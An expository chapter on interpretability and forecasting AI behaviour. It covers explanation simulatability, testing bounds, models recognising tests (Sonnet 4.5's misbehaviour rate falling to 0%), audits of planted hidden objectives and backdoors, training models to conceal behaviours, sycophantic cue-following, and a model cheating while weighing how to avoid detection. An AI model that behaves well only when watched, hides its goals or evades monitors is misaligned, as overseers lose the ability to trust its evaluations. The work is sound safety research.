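GPT-4's score was the KL divergence between the probability of "yes" it predicted for a model and the model's actual probability. Zero is perfect, and predicting 60% when the actual probability is 80% gives about 0.09. Without explanations, the average score was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, so no method reliably improved the predictions. Some effects on single topics were larger. Showing GPT-4 a similar question with a different answer improved the score on sycophancy from 0.19 to 0.15 for one model, while the other model's own justifications worsened the score on situational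 awareness from 0.12 to 0.27.

GPT-4 could use a good explanation. Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula whose workings they knew. A vague description of the formula reduced the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. They also gave ten people some of the original questions. On average, the explanations didn't clearly help them either, although some did on hiring decisions. The null result therefore seems to be due more to the explanations than to the reader. But the two models had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, so their justifications were probably poor by current standards.

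More recent work suggests that how much an explanation helps prediction depends a lot on its form. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. They gave GPT-5-mini a model's answer to the first question in each pair and had it predict the model's answer to the second. The table gives the range of gains across three models.

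| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exact matches (points) |
|---|---|
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| A fluent rewriting of the selected evidence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Much of the gain from written reasoning wasn't specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 on average. Some reasoning also came close to giving away the answer. Hong and Roth give an example of success in which the reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question is when that office was founded.

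### When a model explains itself

Language models can explain their answers fluently, but readers may like an explanation that doesn't help them predict the model's behaviour. For example, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork.

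The explanation is persuasive because it is coherent and its facts are right. To test whether it also predicts GPT-4's other answers, we ask instead whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. Pork belly is pork, so a reader who trusts the explanation will expect another yes. GPT-4 answered no, so its first answer didn't come from a rule about pork that it applies consistently.

Chen and colleagues measured how well a model's explanations help a reader predict its answers, testing each explanation on many altered versions of the original question. An explanation's precision is the share of these questions on which the reader correctly infers the model's answer, leaving out those for which the explanation implies no answer. Its generality is higher when the questions it covers are more varied. GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81–84% on yes-or-no questions that require several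 facts.

When Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer the models had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the content of the explanations affects what readers infer. But they didn't measure how well readers would have predicted the answers without an explanation, so 84% may overstate how much the explanations help. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility were almost uncorrelated with its precision (0.01), although raters agreed moderately with one another (0.39). Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore make the explanations more persuasive without making them more predictive.

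Mayne and colleagues added the missing comparison and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A typical question describes a patient and asks whether they have heart disease, and the changed question describes a patient who differs in one or two respects. Five other language models predicted the tested models' answers to 7,000 such questions. Self-explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which is 11–37% of the possible improvement.

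This shows that self-explanations can be useful, but not that they describe what happened inside the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. These substitutes provided 88–95% of the benefit. In the GPT-5 family, self-explanations delivered 35.9% of the possible improvement and the substitutes 31.7%. Self-explanations kept a small advantage in all five families, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But most of the benefit came from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer.

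Explanations helped on average, but in about 6–15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

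### Training models to give predictive explanations

If simulatability can be scored automatically, it can also serve as a training reward. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that let another model predict their answers to changed questions. In one setting, the original question contained a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the changed question left it out. A model could follow the cue as long as its reasoning showed that it was doing so.

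On one dataset, the share of cue-driven answers that the reader could detect from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. After training, when a user suggested that eating a husband's last doughnut was fine, the model first reached the opposite view in its reasoning, then wrote there that it would adjust its answer to agree with the user.

The method helped much less with ordinary changes, such as asking the same question about something else. Prediction accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets it rose even for a reader that saw only the answers. On those two, the models had become more consistent, but their reasoning was no more informative. Training also helped little with cues against an answer, and Hase and Potts found no transfer between the cue setting and the ordinary one. A model's reasoning may therefore leave out other influences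 even when it mentions the influence of a professor's opinion.

### When confidence rises faster than accuracy

Most of these recent results come from using language models in place of people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 people on GPT-4's explanations. Each participant predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed question, first without the explanation and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Seeing the same question twice may account for some of the extra confidence.

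The language models gained far more. Averaged over explanations from three models, a stronger one gained about 15 points and a weaker one about 31. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since the language models could decline to guess. They also agreed with the human participants on only about 60% of predictions, so a large gain for a language model is weak evidence that people will benefit.

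The explanations that helped people most stated a criterion that also answered the changed question. Explanations did harm when they included a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the changed question, and some participants then changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant reasoned that GPT-4 would answer that police officers are in danger, because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. Such cases were too rare to lower overall accuracy. Accuracy fell for only one of the seven kinds of changed question, from 56% to 54%, which could easily be chance.

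If people check only the predictions they doubt, explanations that make them more confident can leave more mistakes uncorrected, even if their initial predictions are slightly more accurate. Suppose someone makes 100 predictions and gets 39 wrong without explanations and 37 wrong with them. They check 60 predictions without explanations but only 20 with them. If checking corrects every error it reaches, and errors are equally common among checked and unchecked predictions, about 16 mistakes remain without explanations and 30 with them.

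People have some sense of when they are wrong, so their errors are unlikely to be spread that evenly. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for an image classifier, participants' confidence averaged 2.95 on a four-option scale when their answers were correct and 2.32 when they were wrong. Checking the least confident predictions first would therefore catch more of the mistakes.

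## What an explanation can say about a deployed model's future behaviour

A developer deciding whether to release a language model has to predict how it will behave once people are using it. This is harder than predicting a network's answers to new test sentences, because people will use the model in situations nobody tested, and a failure too rare to show up in a test can still happen every day among millions of users. The developer may also train the model further, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

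### Which parts of an explanation still hold

An explanation usually combines facts about a network's weights with observations of its activations on a sample of text. The Llama neuron that promotes "John" always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, and this holds for any input as long as the weights stay the same. The list of contexts that activate the neuron comes from a sample, so the neuron may also activate in contexts that aren't on the list.

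| What changes | What should still hold | What needs checking again |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are unfamiliar | What each component does with a given vector | Which components activate, and what the others do meanwhile |
| The failure is very rare | The same | Any claim based on an average over typical text |
| The developer trains the model further | Perhaps the roles of many neurons | Everything computed from the old weights |
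| The model recognises tests | What the researchers observed during the tests | Whether the model works the same way in ordinary use |

Unfamiliar inputs can change how even tiny networks process information. In the bracket task, some attention heads switched to a different pattern on new strings. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) points out that current models also rely on random sampling, multi-turn conversations and calls to outside tools, which make the whole computation much more complicated. An explanation of how a model chooses one token covers a small part of this process.

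Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several retrained models with the same neuron in the original, and concluded that the retraining had reused functions the neurons already had. If that is typical, many existing descriptions of neurons will still be accurate after further training, and comparing the new version with the earlier one can show which descriptions to check.

Their other, less reassuring case study examined public models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where the unlearning generalised, it seemed to work like a backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge may therefore be a poor predictor of how the model will score after further training.

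### What testing alone can establish

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/10,000.

At a billion uses a day, that rate would produce 300,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show it. The model would have to pass three billion tests in a row to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

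Even this limit assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer makes 10,000 prompts from 100 templates, and prompts from the same template tend to pass or fail together, the test is closer to 100 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 3%.

It also assumes that people will use the model in the ways the developer tested. Suppose 1% of uses, or ten million a day, are of a kind that the tests left out. The model could fail in all of them, even if the developer ran many more tests of the kinds already covered.

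Developers also search for inputs that make a model fail. This finds failures much faster than random testing, but it doesn't show how often the model would fail in ordinary use, because the inputs aren't typical.

### What an internal explanation would have to add

An explanation could lower the upper limit on a model's failure rate by identifying a condition that every failure requires. Suppose researchers know that a model can fail only when a certain direction is strongly active, which happens in one of every 1,000 uses. They test the model on 10,000 cases in which the direction is strongly active, and it passes them all. Its failure rate in such cases is then at most about 3 in 10,000, and its overall rate is at most about a thousandth of that. For a model used a billion times a day, this lowers the limit from 300,000 failures a day to 300.

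All of this improvement depends on the model failing only in ways that involve the direction. If it can also fail in other ways, the 10,000 special cases provide no information about those failures. The ordinary tests do, but the limit they give for those failures is still about 300,000 a day. So a correct and detailed account of the main cause of failure doesn't lower the overall limit without good evidence that there are no other causes.

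That is why the unexplained part of a network matters here. Even the natural language autoencoders from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left 20–40% of the variation in activations unexplained. Some of this may be irrelevant to the models' behaviour, but it isn't safe to assume that all of it is.

Researchers often check whether a remainder matters by deleting it and measuring the model's average loss, but an average is a poor guide to rare events. Suppose deleting some activations raises a model's loss from 2 to 7 in one of every 10,000 texts and has no effect on the others. The average rises by 0.0005, or 0.025%, which is less than a hundredth of the 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues measured after deleting Qwen's weakest activations. A rare failure could therefore depend on a combination of weak activations that look unimportant on average.

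Another approach is to calculate how often a rare event will happen instead of waiting for it. Suppose a failure requires two internal conditions, each occurring in one of every 10,000 uses. Researchers can measure both rates from a sample of a few million uses. If the conditions are independent, they occur together in one of every 100 million uses, or about ten times a day if the model is used a billion times a day. A test with 10,000 inputs would almost certainly not include such a case.

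But the conditions might always occur together, perhaps because the same unusual request causes both. The failure would then happen 100,000 times a day, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10,000. The Alignment Research Center aims to develop formal estimates of this kind. These estimates would start from the network's weights and a description of its inputs, treat quantities as independent by default, and correct for relationships found in the weights. They wouldn't need a description in words, but their accuracy would still depend on how well they accounted for the relationships that matter in rare cases and for the inputs the model will receive.

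### When a model recognises a test

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's interpretability team found a direction for recognising tests by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts. Subtracting this direction while the model ran raised the rate to about 8%.

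The intervention only partly suppressed the awareness, so 8% might be too low. It might also be too high, because changing a model's activations can itself cause bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty for such experiments. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size is again a useful control. Either way, a developer who had looked only at the 0% would have made a badly wrong forecast.

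Models often don't mention that they suspect a test. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for unspoken suspicion in several sets of transcripts:

| Transcripts | Share with signs of unspoken suspicion |
|---|---|
| A test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding ability | 26% of problems |
| Real conversations from users who had agreed to share them | Under 1% |

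Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check these figures against the truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. They instead checked whether the figures changed as expected, and found that rewriting test prompts to be more realistic reduced the signs of suspicion.

This is reasonable evidence, but an artificial prompt contains clues that it is artificial, and the verbaliser's output may reflect those clues rather than an inference the model has made from them. More realistic prompts would lower the figures in either case. An intervention can distinguish the two cases, because removing an inference the model had actually made should change its behaviour.

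In one experiment, the researchers showed that the descriptions can have some connection to later behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and a description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

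How much recognition weakens the earlier calculation depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognised a random 26% of 10,000 tests and always behaved well in those, 7,400 informative tests would remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise only from 3 to about 4 in 10,000. But a model is more likely to become suspicious when a prompt offers an obvious chance to misbehave. If it recognises all of those prompts as tests, passing them gives no evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity.

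### Audits of planted behaviours

Researchers can test whether an audit detects hidden problems by planting one. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, doing whatever it believed the automatic scorers used in training would reward. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary conversations. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

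That comparison may overstate how useful looking inside the model was, because the fourth team also lacked the training data. Anthropic says the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace odd behaviour to the data that caused it. A real fault may come from a few documents among billions, or from no particular documents at all.

Anthropic therefore repeated the game without access to the data. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, all driven by one hidden motivation. An automated auditor found the motivation 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder was trained only on generic text, which did not include the target's special training data.

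This is a large relative improvement, but a clean result from such an audit is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden motivation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has one. If an audit would find it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8.6%. At least one of twenty independent audits would find the motivation 96% of the time, but repeated audits with the same tool are likely to miss the same things. In a real investigation, the auditor also has to recognise the right answer among several wrong ones, with nobody to confirm it.

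A model's future behaviour is harder to predict when the model has been trained to conceal it. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, includes a procedure for this training. Another language model rewrites answers that might reveal the behaviour. The new answer must be helpful without hinting at the behaviour, even when it has to begin with words chosen in advance, and it can change the subject if necessary. An auditor who asks such a model about itself should therefore learn very little.

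In January 2026, Anthropic tested whether its usual audits would catch models trained to sabotage the company openly. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* reports that they can. Open sabotage is one of the easier cases, and a model that behaved badly only in rare circumstances would be a different problem.

Shone and Dunlap looked for planted behaviours in the weights, where a behaviour can leave traces even if the auditor never triggers it. They compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals and built auditing methods from the differences. Some of the retrained models had backdoors, some had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, and others had picked up a trait from apparently unrelated data. The neurons helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours. The method needs a clean earlier version of the model, so it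 is less suited to problems that were there from the start.

A method that detects a backdoor may not help remove it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models along a direction obtained with a published method for detecting "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when their input contains a trigger. This direction worked no better than random ones. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. *Ghost Hunt* also warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

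All these results probably make audits look easier than they are. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave unusually clear traces in its activations, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of them. A problem that arises during the long and varied training of a commercial model may leave much fainter traces.

### How much understanding to aim for

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how a network works, but by December 2025 it had changed its approach. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they were disappointed by progress towards that goal, both their own and others'. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and self-repair made the results of interventions hard to interpret. They now advise choosing a practical problem, finding a task that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first.

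Their own work on sparse autoencoders was one reason. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, without knowing what a given level of accuracy would make possible. They say they learned much more from practical tasks, including some on which the autoencoders failed. The Sonnet 4.5 episode supports their case, since a direction from one pair of prompts worked at least as well as anything found with sparse autoencoders.

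The tasks they propose can also test understanding. A researcher might predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively, or write an input by hand that should fool it. They also warn against optimising too hard for a substitute task. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that lies strategically.

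Nanda and colleagues regard full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, to be judged by its results on tasks, and they don't want all work on it to stop. But according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that important discoveries rarely start from a plan for using them, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work, so researchers who think such work can reduce the risks should generally prefer it.

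*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more specifically that the pragmatic programme keeps the work that scores well, which may not be the work that produces the most understanding. The programme compares interpretability methods, which take a lot of resources, with less demanding methods that don't look inside the model. The paper also argues that natural language autoencoders fail on both usefulness and understanding, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a claim and the verbaliser may have invented it. The point about tracing is fair, but the audit results show that the verdict on usefulness is too harsh.

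Cammarata challenges the premise that full understanding is out of reach. If a network's own neurons are readable, which is still disputed, researchers can skip the difficult step of decomposing it. They could study neurons and circuits directly and have AI agents run large numbers of experiments.

Pragmatic methods have already found individual failures and shown that a test has stopped working, neither of which requires a complete explanation of the network. Showing that a failure has only one possible cause requires a nearly complete one. Reverse-engineering 90% of a network wouldn't be enough if the cause might lie in the other 10%. The pragmatic programme therefore has much more to offer for a release next month, but its successes aren't evidence that a model is safe at the scale of a billion uses a day.

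### Internal evidence in release decisions

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. The autoencoders' descriptions of Opus's activations led auditors to the faulty training data that made it answer in the wrong language. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection. For both models, they also suggested more suspicion of being tested than the models expressed. A developer can use these findings to decide what to fix and which test results to distrust, but not to estimate how often a model will fail in the future.

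Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved closer to DeepMind's position. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, and now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Tests reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed that it was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

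The team also investigates failures after they happen. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by AI on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on finding out what a model was considering when it acted. Investigators have an advantage over forecasters because they already know which input to study.

Developers can also monitor activations during use, so that they don't have to forecast every situation. Natural language autoencoders need too much compute to do this at scale, since they generate hundreds of tokens about each activation. Probes need much less, but because failures are rare, most of their alarms would be false, as with descriptions of rarely active neurons. If a model failed 300,000 times in a billion daily uses, a probe that caught 90% of the failures and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else would miss 30,000 failures a day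 and raise about ten million false alarms.
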